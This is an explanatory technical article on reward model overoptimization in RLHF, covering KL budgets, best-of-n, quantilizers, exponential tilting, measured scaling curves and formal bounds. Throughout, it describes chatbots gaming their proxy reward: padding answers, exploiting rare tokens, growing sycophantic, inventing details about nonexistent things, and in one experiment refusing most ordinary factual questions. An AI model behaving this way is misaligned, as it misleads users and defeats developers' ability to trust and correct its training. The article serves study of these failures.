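# Goodhart Effects under Mild and KL-Regularized Optimization: Empirical Curves and Formal Bounds

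## What does it mean to optimize a proxy only mildly?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to turn a language model, which at first only continues text, into a chatbot that people find helpful. People compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the one they prefer. Nobody can read every answer the model produces during training, so the developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which scores any answer by predicting people's preferences. They then train the chatbot to give answers that score higher.

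That score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that is hard to measure. Each answer has a true reward V, which is how good the answer really is, and a proxy reward U, which is the score. The error X is the difference between them, so U = V + X. For example, a long, confident answer can have a high U and an unremarkable V. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, when training against a reward model goes wrong, it tends to produce answers like this, and sometimes strings of rare tokens (the word fragments in which language models write) that happen to trigger a flaw in the reward model. Since V is hard to observe, experimenters often use a substitute. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, took its score as V, and trained other reward models on its labels.

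In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in a paper on British monetary management, that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 paper *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came about two decades later. Gao and colleagues credit its modern form to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin, while Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, cite a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern. When the proxy is a reward model, true reward usually improves for a while as the model's score rises, and then gets worse.

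Optimizing a proxy mildly means raising the proxy score, U, while keeping the new policy within a stated distance of the base policy, π₀. Mathematically, a chatbot is a policy, which assigns each prompt a probability distribution over possible answers, and π₀ is the chatbot before anyone optimizes it against the score. The reward model learned from answers much like those of π₀, so its errors should be smallest on such answers. Kwa and colleagues describe staying among them as the main purpose of the limit that RLHF developers impose.

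### What a nat is worth

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an optimized policy π it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. The logarithm is natural, which makes the unit the nat, about 1.44 bits. The fraction π(y)/π₀(y) is the density ratio, the number of times likelier an output has become, so the KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the optimized policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two policies agree, and infinite if π ever produces something that π₀ never could.

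The size of a nat is easier to judge in terms of selection. Suppose someone draws answers from the base policy until one lands in a chosen set, and keeps that one. The KL divergence of this procedure from the base policy is minus the logarithm of the set's base probability, as OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains. One nat is enough to confine the chatbot to any set that holds 1/e, or about 37%, of its ordinary output. Two nats suffice for a set that holds 14%, and ten nats for one that holds about one answer in 22,000. Ten nats is a lot of selection, but over a 200-token answer it averages only 0.05 nats per token, because the divergences at successive tokens add up to the divergence of the whole answer.

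KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when a policy makes one answer far more likely. Suppose the base policy gives an answer once in a billion times, and a new policy gives it once in a hundred times and otherwise behaves as before. The density ratio of that answer is ten million, yet the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. A chatbot with a small KL divergence from the base policy therefore behaves ordinarily most of the time, but can still give some answers that the base policy almost never would.

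A KL budget, K, is the largest KL divergence that the developers allow. They can stay within it in several ways, and which one they choose matters more than one might expect.

### Picking from samples

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged. It draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 did better than the version trained by reinforcement learning but used far more computation per answer.

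Its KL divergence follows from a short calculation. Rank all outputs by proxy reward and let u be the share of the base policy's output that scores no higher than a given one. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density ratio at rank u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Its average logarithm under best-of-n is

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

For large n, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is about log n − 1 nats. Multiplying the number of samples by ten adds only 2.3 nats, so best-of-n suits small amounts of optimization. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per answer.

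*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence, close to exact only when the base policy is unlikely to produce the same output twice among the n draws. Most people who use the formula don't state this assumption. The paper's counterexample is a fair coin with reward 1 for heads. Best-of-n returns heads with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The assumption is usually harmless for paragraphs of text but fails badly for yes-or-no answers.

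Quantile selection sets the cutoff directly. Jessica Taylor proposed it for AI agents in general (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *New paper*, 2015). She was concerned about agents that maximize a utility function from which their operators have left something out, such as a stock trader built to make money regardless of whether it crashes the market. Her quantilizer ranks the options by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. Carey (2019) notes in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the agent imitates the base policy when q = 1 and becomes a maximizer as q approaches 0.

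The KL divergence of top-q selection is log(1/q), by the same argument as for any chosen set. No output becomes more than 1/q times likelier than before, and that ceiling is the source of the safety bound for quantilizers. Best-of-n has a ceiling too, at n, but for the same KL divergence it is up to e times higher, as a comparison of the two methods shows:

| Best-of-n | KL (nats) | Top fraction q with the same KL | Largest density ratio, best-of-n | Largest density ratio, top-q |
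|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 53% | 4 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 16% | 16 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.7% | 100 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.27% | 1,000 | 370 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.0045% | 60,000 | 22,000 |

### Penalties, caps and exponential tilting

In RLHF proper the developers change the model's weights by reinforcement learning, and they usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The training then aims at the policy with the largest value of

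E[U] − (1/λ) · KL(π‖π₀),

where E[U] is the policy's average proxy reward and 1/λ is the weight of the penalty. A large λ means a weak penalty and strong optimization. This problem has an exact solution: multiply each output's base probability by exp(λU), then divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities again sum to 1. The operation is called exponential tilting, and λ is its strength.

The tilted policy, written π_λ, is the optimum because the objective can be rewritten as (1/λ) · log Z − (1/λ) · KL(π‖π_λ). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_λ.

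Developers can also cap the KL divergence instead of penalizing it. The policy that maximizes proxy reward with a KL divergence of at most K is the tilted policy whose KL divergence is exactly K, unless K is large enough for the chatbot to give its top-scoring answer every time. In practice the two methods overlap, since trainers often adjust the penalty weight during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, as Kwa and colleagues note. Reinforcement learning only approximates the tilted policy, and the result may differ from it substantially.

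A chatbot with just three possible answers shows what tilting does. The numbers here are invented for the purpose.

| Answer | V | X | U | Base probability | Probability at λ = 1 | Probability at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% | 41% | 10% |
| Careful | 1 | 0 | 1 | 29% | 47% | 31% |
| Padded | −1 | 4 | 3 | 1% | 12% | 59% |

The reward model's scores are correct for the plain and careful answers and badly wrong for the padded one. At λ = 1, where the KL divergence is 0.30 nats, most of the probability that leaves the plain answer goes to the careful one, and average true reward rises from 0.28 at λ = 0 to 0.35. At λ = 2, where the KL divergence is 2.2 nats, the padded answer has most of the probability. Average proxy reward has risen from 0.32 at λ = 0 to 2.07, but average true reward has fallen to −0.28. The padded answer starts out rare, which keeps its share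 small at first, but its probability relative to the careful answer grows by a factor of e² with every unit of λ.

With a quantilizer at q = 0.3, the same chatbot never gives the plain answer. It chooses between the other two in their original proportions, so it gives the careful answer 97% of the time and the padded one 3%. The KL divergence is 1.2 nats and the average true reward is 0.93. Tilting at the same KL divergence (λ ≈ 1.6) gets more proxy reward, 1.5 against 1.07, because tilting maximizes proxy reward for a given KL divergence. However, its average true reward is 0.07. This ranking would reverse if X were 0 everywhere, because the policy with the most U at a given KL divergence would then also have the most V. The example still shows that a KL budget does not by itself determine how much harm the errors do.

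Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that in real models, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization, and they advise against using KL to compare methods. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without optimizing the reward further, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal while adding very little KL. KL works well as a measure within a single method.

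### Light and heavy tails

The padded answer caused harm because its error was large relative to its rarity. How the size of errors trades off against their rarity depends on the upper tail of X, meaning the probability that X exceeds some high value x. Kwa and colleagues use the standard definition, under which a distribution is heavy-tailed if exp(t·x) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive t. This means the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. All other distributions are light-tailed.

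Three distributions show how differently tails can shrink. Under a standard normal distribution, each further unit of x divides the tail probability P(X > x) by a larger factor than the last. Under an exponential distribution with P(X > x) = e⁻ˣ, every further unit divides it by the same factor, about 2.7. Under a power law such as P(X > x) = 1/x³, doubling x always divides the probability by 8, whether from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Going from 10 to 20 divides the exponential's tail probability by about 22,000, and the normal's by a number with more than sixty digits.

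A budget of 10 nats is enough to select the top one in 22,000 outputs by error. These are the outputs with X above 3.9 under the normal curve, above 10 under the exponential, and above 28 under the power law. With 20 nats, the thresholds rise to 5.9, 20 and roughly 790.

The exponential distribution is the borderline case between light and heavy tails, and it counts as light. A normal error can be tilted by any λ, which shifts the bell curve to the right by λ. An exponential error can be tilted only when λ is below 1, and its mean then becomes 1/(1 − λ). At λ = 1 the growth of exp(λx) exactly cancels the decay of the tail, leaving a flat line with infinite total weight, so no tilted distribution exists. A power-law error can't be tilted by any λ above 0, because exp(λx) eventually outgrows any power of x. The lognormal distribution is also heavy in this sense, although its tail is thinner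 than any power law's.

A language model's errors cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Its inputs have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them and the largest error is finite. Kwa and colleagues therefore call errors effectively heavy-tailed if they get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well over their actual range. Whether errors are heavy-tailed changes the effect of optimization. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model in which the measure is the goal plus a random discrepancy. In that model, normal discrepancies produce only a weak Goodhart effect, but when the discrepancy follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

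### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Tails describe how big the errors are, and Goodhart effects also differ in how the errors come about. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms.

- *Regressional*: choosing answers by an imperfect score selects for error as well as for quality, so the winners are on average less good than their scores suggest.
- *Extremal*: optimization pushes outputs into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when longer answers are better up to a point and the reward model goes on favoring length beyond it.
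- *Causal*: someone intervenes on a feature that merely accompanies quality, for instance by padding answers because informative answers tend to be long.
- *Adversarial*: another agent with its own aims exploits the proxy, as in the story of the colonial bounty on dead cobras in India, which led people to breed cobras.

Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable, since any inexact measure will show it. Mild optimization is mainly a defense against the extremal effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, and that optimizing too hard takes a system out of the typical range. It compares the regressional effect to interpolation and the extremal effect to extrapolation, and warns that the extremal effect is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply as the system scales up. Gao and colleagues did not expect their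 experiments to capture adversarial effects, because they judged their models not powerful enough to manipulate a reward model on purpose. They cautioned that their measured curves might not hold for models that are.

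## How do proxy and true reward move as the KL budget grows?

Before 2022, people who trained chatbots against reward models had often seen true reward fall while the proxy score rose, but careful measurements were missing because each data point requires many human judgments. Gao and colleagues used the gold model instead of human judges, so they could score as many answers as they liked. Most later measurements copy their design.

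### The first curves

The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot trained on human feedback. The usual base policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on answers that people had written. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair to the same prompt, and always marked the answer with the higher gold score as better. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They dropped two smaller proxies that did barely better than chance.

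They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small). They switched the KL penalty off except in the runs that tested it, so the policy could drift as far as training took it. They shifted all scores so that the base policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold score of 0.5 therefore means half a standard deviation better than the base policy's average.

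With both methods, gold reward rose at first and later fell, while proxy reward kept rising well past that point. The curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts. The curve for a single prompt can be erratic, as Gao and colleagues show with a riddle and a 12-million-parameter proxy.

| Best-of-n | KL (nats) | Answer with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
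| 1 | 0 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | 1.4 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 3.6 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | 7.0 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | 9.3 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten samples, the proxy ranked the right answer highest, but with thirty it ranked a worse one above it. In the last row, the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, although the sponge is the answer to the riddle. This shows a weakness of the whole method, since the "true reward" in these experiments is a bigger model's score, and that model also makes errors.

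### Two laws and where they peak

Gao and colleagues plot reward against d = √KL. The square root is natural because a small change to a policy costs KL in proportion to the square of its size, so d behaves like a distance. They tried several formulas and settled on one for each method:

- best-of-n: V(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: V(d) = d(α − β log d)

V(d) is the average gold reward above the base policy's level, and α and β are positive constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. Larger proxies and more comparisons give better curves.

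For best-of-n, the slope α − 2βd is zero at d = α/2β, where the gain peaks at α²/4β. (A figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position.) The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's distance and therefore four times its KL.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. The gain peaks where the slope is zero, at d = exp(α/β − 1), and equals βd there. It returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e times the peak value of d and e² ≈ 7.4 times the KL.

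Gao and colleagues plot the peaks of their curves but do not list them in nats. The curves can still be compared without those numbers, because α and β cancel when each curve is measured relative to its own peak. If s is the distance divided by the distance at the peak, the share of the peak gain is 2s − s² for best-of-n and s(1 − log s) for reinforcement learning.

| KL as a multiple of the peak's KL | Share of the peak gain, best-of-n | Share of the peak gain, reinforcement learning |
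|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 44% | 60% |
| 1/4 | 75% | 85% |
| 1/2 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

If the laws hold, stopping too early loses less true reward than stopping too late. A developer who stops at a quarter of the KL that maximizes true reward keeps at least three quarters of the maximum gain. One who goes to four times that KL loses all of the gain with best-of-n and more than a third of it with reinforcement learning. With best-of-n, stopping early also takes far fewer samples. If the peak were at 8 nats, reaching it would take about 8,000 samples per answer, while 19 samples would get 75% of the gain.

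Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then fitted new data at n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Few curves in this literature have passed a test that strict, since the formula was fixed before the new data existed. However, using sixty times as many samples increased d by only 30%. For the reinforcement learning law, they fitted the constants to the early part of each run and compared the result with the rest, but this was a weaker test because they had picked the formula after seeing such data.

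They never found a good formula for the proxy reward. It grows roughly linearly with d, but a linear fit doesn't extrapolate well. This matters in practice because, outside the laboratory, developers can see only the proxy reward.

### The first tenth of a nat

The reinforcement learning law fails at the start of the curve, where mild optimization takes place. Its slope, α − β − β log d, goes to infinity as d goes to 0, which would mean that the first small step away from the base policy improves answers at an unlimited rate. Gao and colleagues note this in a footnote. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which has a finite slope at the origin, but it extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power of d, but the best-fitting exponents were so small that the curve was nearly the logarithm again.

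An infinite slope is impossible for a reason that has nothing to do with reward models. Take exponential tilting at a very small λ. Average true reward rises by about λ·Cov(V, U), and the KL divergence is about λ²·Var(U)/2. Eliminating λ gives

gain ≈ √2 · ρ · σ · √K,

where ρ is the correlation between V and U across the base policy's answers and σ is the standard deviation of V. Since ρ is at most 1, and since tilting by V itself is the best that any policy could do, no policy can start with a slope steeper than 1.41σ per unit of d. On Gao and colleagues' scale, where σ is 1, a budget of 0.01 nats can buy at most about 0.14. However α and β turn out, the logarithmic law exceeds this limit when d is small enough.

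If true reward is normally distributed, the same limit holds at every budget. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that the gain is then at most σ√(2K), which is 1.4 standard deviations at 1 nat and 4 at 8 nats. This accounts for the square-root rise in the measured curves. But normality is an idealization. In the gold scores of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts, they found that all four distributions had a longer tail on the bad side than on the good side.

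Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, take the small-budget formula one term further. Under exponential tilting the gain is approximately A√K + B·K. The first coefficient, A, is the √2·ρ·σ above. The second is

B = E[(V − E[V])·Z²] − (2/3)·ρσ·E[Z³],

where Z is the proxy reward rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. If B is negative the curve bends down. That happens when answers with extreme scores are worse than average, or when a useful proxy has a few very high scores and so uses up KL quickly. With A as α and −B as β, this is the best-of-n law.

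Unlike the other experiments here, theirs mostly used human ratings as true reward. They used collections of summaries, translations and stories rated by several people, estimated A and B from 30% of the items, and predicted the gain on the remaining 70% as they gave more weight to items with high proxy scores. Across the collections, the two-term formula was more accurate than A alone and than a formula based only on how consistent the raters were. They tested the formula only up to 0.10 nats and make no forecast beyond that.

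The chatbot with three answers (plain, careful and padded) shows why this caution is justified. Its A is 0.46 and its B is −0.44. At 0.05 nats the formula gives a gain of 0.080, close to the exact gain of 0.075. But it puts the peak at 0.27 nats, when the true peak is at 0.13. Measurements near the base policy predict the first gains well but the peak poorly, because the padded answer is still rare there.

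### What reinforcement learning does with its budget

Reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the chatbot and to make it worse, because the two methods search differently. Best-of-n only picks among the base policy's own answers, while each PPO step starts from where the last one ended. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d, the square root of the KL, grew at a roughly steady rate.

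The two methods looked much more alike with gold reward plotted against proxy reward instead of KL. Reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between proxy and gold, then reached a higher gold peak. Choi and colleagues saw a similar inefficiency at small budgets. When they trained a model on preferences, the gain was about half of what ideal tilting would have given for the same KL. This factor is rough because the comparison used another reward model as the true reward and three training runs.

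Some of this loss must come from the training, because exact calculations show no great difference between the methods. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a small set of possible outputs in which the proxy overrates some rare bad ones. Average true reward starts at 0.31. With exponential tilting, it rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 at λ = 20. With best-of-n, it rises to about 0.68 and then falls toward 0.10. The rise and fall does not depend on quirks of training, since no neural network is involved.

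Gao and colleagues then restored the KL penalty at several strengths. Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the KL level off sooner, so the run ended at an earlier point on the same curve, as it would if training were stopped early. The penalty raised proxy reward at a given KL, as expected from theory, but not gold reward, so the gap between the two widened.

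On this evidence, a KL penalty doesn't improve the curve, and it helps only if its strength stops the policy near the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO also keeps each update small, which slows the growth of KL. This built-in limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, though the team did not know why.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama chatbots for 600 steps with a penalty weight (1/λ) of 0.005, using the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as true reward. Proxy reward kept rising, while true reward flattened out without collapsing. In one run, true reward peaked at step 370 and then hardly moved. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain was error, depending on the pairing of chatbot and proxy.

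They attribute the plateau to the penalty, which fits the idea that a penalty stops the policy at some point on the curve. The direct evidence is weak. Gold reward fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak when they reduced the penalty weight to 0.001, compared with at most 0.007 at weights of 0.01 and 0.05. But these were single runs, and the drops in the main experiment already ranged from 0 to 0.10.

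With both proxies, a harmless-looking plateau in average gold reward also hid large changes in the chatbots' behavior. Wang and colleagues asked the chatbots about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. The base policies invented details 83% and 95% of the time, and after training against the Qwen proxy the chatbots did so 97% to 100% of the time. Training against the Llama proxy had the opposite effect, and the chatbots left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, compared with 10% and 21% for the base policies.

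There is no standard penalty weight to copy from one model to the next. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes sweeping six values from 0 to 0.2 and choosing 0.01 for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and 0.1 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

### Training without a reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model, for example by using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO rests on the formula for the tilted policy, in which the logarithm of an answer's density ratio is λU minus a constant. Solving for U gives (1/λ)·log(π/π₀) plus a constant, so the policy already contains a reward model. DPO puts this expression where the reward model's score would go and trains the chatbot directly on people's comparisons. It uses no reinforcement learning, and the original version never uses answers written by the new policy.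 There is no outside score to exploit, so one might hope that DPO would remove the problem.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used about 92,000 comparisons and seven penalty weights. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same comparisons. They measured true reward as the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

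For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL grew. IPO was the least affected and had lower KL at the same penalty weight. Many runs did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse as the KL kept rising. Rafailov and colleagues repeated the experiment for DPO and SLiC with a Gemma model and a different dataset, and saw the same tendency. They also tried a known correction for the increasingly long answers that DPO produces, which shifted the curve but did not remove the decline.

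They fitted the reinforcement learning law to their win rates and found it surprisingly accurate, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is in effect the best-of-n law, did about as well, so the data don't distinguish the two laws. Each win rate comes from 256 prompts, which alone gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences in fit mean little.

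### Does a larger chatbot turn sooner?

Gao and colleagues optimized base policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy and found that the larger policy did not exploit the proxy's flaws faster. The 6-billion model started out better and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. Repeating the comparison with a much larger proxy gave similar results. From only these two policy sizes, they suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback works like updating a prior, with the base policy as the prior, so that a bigger policy merely starts from a better one.

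Rafailov and colleagues found that model size mattered a great deal. Under the same penalties, their 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the larger ones and began to deteriorate almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model held up better. The two results can be reconciled because the policy in DPO is also the reward model, so making it larger also improves the proxy. Gao and colleagues likewise found that larger proxies withstand more optimization.

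Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) present a harder case in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained Qwen3 chatbots of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write short stories using online DPO. At each step, the chatbot writes two new stories for a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the chatbot learns from the choice. The judge is a language model that either gives its verdict at once or writes out its reasoning first. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained to predict which of two human-written stories had more Reddit votes.

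Raychev and colleagues report Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a head-to-head comparison. With a 4-billion-parameter chatbot and a reasoning judge of the same size, the judge's rating of the chatbot rose from 1,808 at step 320 to 1,971 at step 460, while the gold judge's rating fell from 803 to 501. The gold ratings imply that the step-320 version would beat the step-460 version about 85% of the time.

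Larger chatbots peaked earlier in training. Trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 0.6- and 1.7-billion chatbots peaked near the end of the run, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the 8-billion one around step 130. This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, but they compared peaks by KL, while Raychev and colleagues compared them by training step. A larger model could peak at an earlier step without peaking at a smaller KL if it moved further from its base policy at each step. In Gao and colleagues' runs, however, the larger model moved less per step, so this explanation would require the newer set-up to differ in that respect. The pattern also depended on the judge. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger chatbots kept scoring higher.

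The surviving KL figures from this work can't establish how proxy and true reward move as the KL budget grows. Raychev and colleagues lowered DPO's penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.002 with a verdict-only judge, and the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. The corresponding KL values were 0.061 and 0.887, but an earlier analysis had smoothed them, and Raychev and colleagues caution against deriving a safe KL threshold from them. The weakest penalty they tried gave the highest peak gold rating, so in that set-up a stricter penalty would have lowered quality without preventing any visible harm.

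Aouad and colleagues stayed closer to the original design. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, which takes best-of-n up to 8 nats. They swept both best-of-n and exponential tilting and measured how the peak gold reward on each curve depends on the amount of training data. This relationship was nearly the same for both methods. They report the heights of the peaks but not their positions, so we can't tell from their results whether the peak has moved since 2022.

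All of these curves are only as reliable as the model used as the gold judge. Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories one of their chatbots wrote at its peak gold rating opened with the same line. They also had a second, much larger judge compare the best chatbots trained with verdict-only judges to those trained with reasoning judges. The gold judge had rated the verdict-only chatbots clearly higher, but the second judge preferred them in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance.

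## Why does true reward turn down instead of merely lagging behind?

The regressional Goodhart effect, in which optimizing the proxy selects for its errors along with quality, explains why true reward lags behind proxy reward. It doesn't explain why true reward eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments while proxy reward kept rising. For exponential tilting, an exact formula distinguishes lagging from falling.

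### The covariance identity

The average true reward of the tilted policy is

E_λ[V] = Σ π₀(y) · V(y) · exp(λU(y)) / Z(λ),

with Z(λ) as the normalizing total. Now increase λ slightly. Differentiating exp(λU) multiplies each term by U, which gives E_λ[UV]. Differentiating 1/Z(λ) gives −E_λ[U]·E_λ[V]. Together they make a covariance:

dE_λ[V]/dλ = Cov_λ(U, V).

The same steps with U in place of V give dE_λ[U]/dλ = Var_λ(U). The subscript means that the covariance and variance are computed over the tilted policy's outputs at the current λ, so they change as λ grows.

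As optimization gets stronger, proxy reward U never falls because its rate of change is Var(U), but true reward V can fall because its rate of change is Cov(U, V), which can be negative. True reward rises as long as the current policy's higher-scoring outputs tend to be better, and it peaks where the covariance passes through zero. For each unit of proxy reward gained, true reward changes by Cov(U, V)/Var(U), the slope of the line that best predicts V from U among current outputs.

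Since U = V + X, Cov(V, U) equals Var(V) + Cov(V, X), so true reward can fall only if Cov(V, X) is below −Var(V). This means worse outputs must tend to get larger errors. The errors must also vary more than true reward, because the magnitude of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves the identity for any bounded property of an output and applies it to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. Under weak optimization, training makes a chatbot more sycophantic when agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under stronger optimization, the direction depends on which group has the higher average of exp(λU), and a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can reverse it. The same reward model could therefore make a chatbot less sycophantic under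 a small KL budget and more sycophantic under a large one. If the base policy almost always corrects the user, or almost always agrees, sycophancy changes little unless λ is large.

Best-of-n follows a similar rule. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) show that the covariance between true reward and log u must be zero at the best n, where u is again the output's rank among the base policy's outputs. They use this condition to choose n, which requires true rewards for a sample of outputs, and suggest getting these once from a stronger, more expensive judge.

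### Errors that only slow the gain

Suppose that true reward and error are both normally distributed and independent of each other. Then the average true reward of the outputs with score u is

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[U]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Gao and colleagues prove this formula and show that it nearly holds for independent errors with other distributions, provided that V is normal and the errors stay within a very narrow range. The formula describes the regressional Goodhart effect. If the error varies as much as the quality, an output that scores 2 points above average has an expected quality only 1 point above average.

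Tilting preserves this ratio at every λ. With both variances equal to 1, a budget of 8 nats raises proxy reward by 5.7 and true reward by 2.8. As the budget grows, the gap keeps widening, but true reward never turns down. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that their falling curves must have another cause, and they attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart.

For tilting, the errors don't even have to be normal. The weight exp(λU) is the product of exp(λV) and exp(λX). If V and X are independent, tilting reweights each of them separately, so they stay independent. The covariance of U and V is then just the variance of V, which can't be negative. An independent error of any shape can waste KL under tilting but cannot make true reward fall, as long as the tilted policy exists. (With unbounded heavy-tailed errors it doesn't exist.)

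With selection by rank, the shape of the error matters even when the error is independent of true reward. Suppose true reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model is exact except that it adds 10 points to a random 1% of answers. Picking from the top 10% of answers gives an average true reward of about 1.6 at a KL divergence of 2.3 nats. Picking from the top 1% gives about 0 at 4.6 nats, because nearly every answer in that group was selected for its bonus. Tilting gives only 0.5 at 2.3 nats, but its true reward keeps rising, to 0.8 at 4.6 nats.

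Tilting, best-of-n and top-q selection each assign a density ratio that depends only on the score and never decreases as the score rises. If the expected true reward at a given score, E[V | U = u], also never falls as u rises, optimizing harder with any of these methods cannot lower true reward. A downturn therefore requires outputs at some score to be worse, on average, than outputs at a lower score.

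### A downturn from one output in a thousand

The smallest example of a downturn has three kinds of output. Ordinary outputs have a base probability of 0.899, and their proxy and true rewards are both 0. Good outputs have a base probability of 0.1, and both rewards are 1. Exploits have a base probability of 0.001, a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −5. The proxy reward equals the true reward on 99.9% of the base policy's outputs.

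| λ | KL (nats) | Good outputs | Exploits | Proxy reward | True reward | Cov(U, V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 23% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.199 | 0.12 |
| 1.93 | 0.43 | 42% | 2.9% | 0.48 | 0.276 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 44% | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.275 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 61% | 12% | 0.85 | −0.003 | −0.61 |
| 4 | 2.66 | 58% | 32% | 1.22 | −1.01 | −1.37 |

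True reward peaks where the covariance is zero. With y = exp(λ), this condition reduces to y² + 14.98y − 149.83 = 0, so y = 6.86 and λ = 1.93. At the peak, exploits are still less than 3% of the outputs. By 1.16 nats, true reward has fallen back to its starting value of 0.095, and beyond that the policy is worse than the unoptimized one.

The share of good outputs keeps rising well after true reward peaks, reaching 61% at λ = 3. But exploits, like the padded answer in the earlier example, start out rare and become steadily more common relative to good outputs as λ increases.

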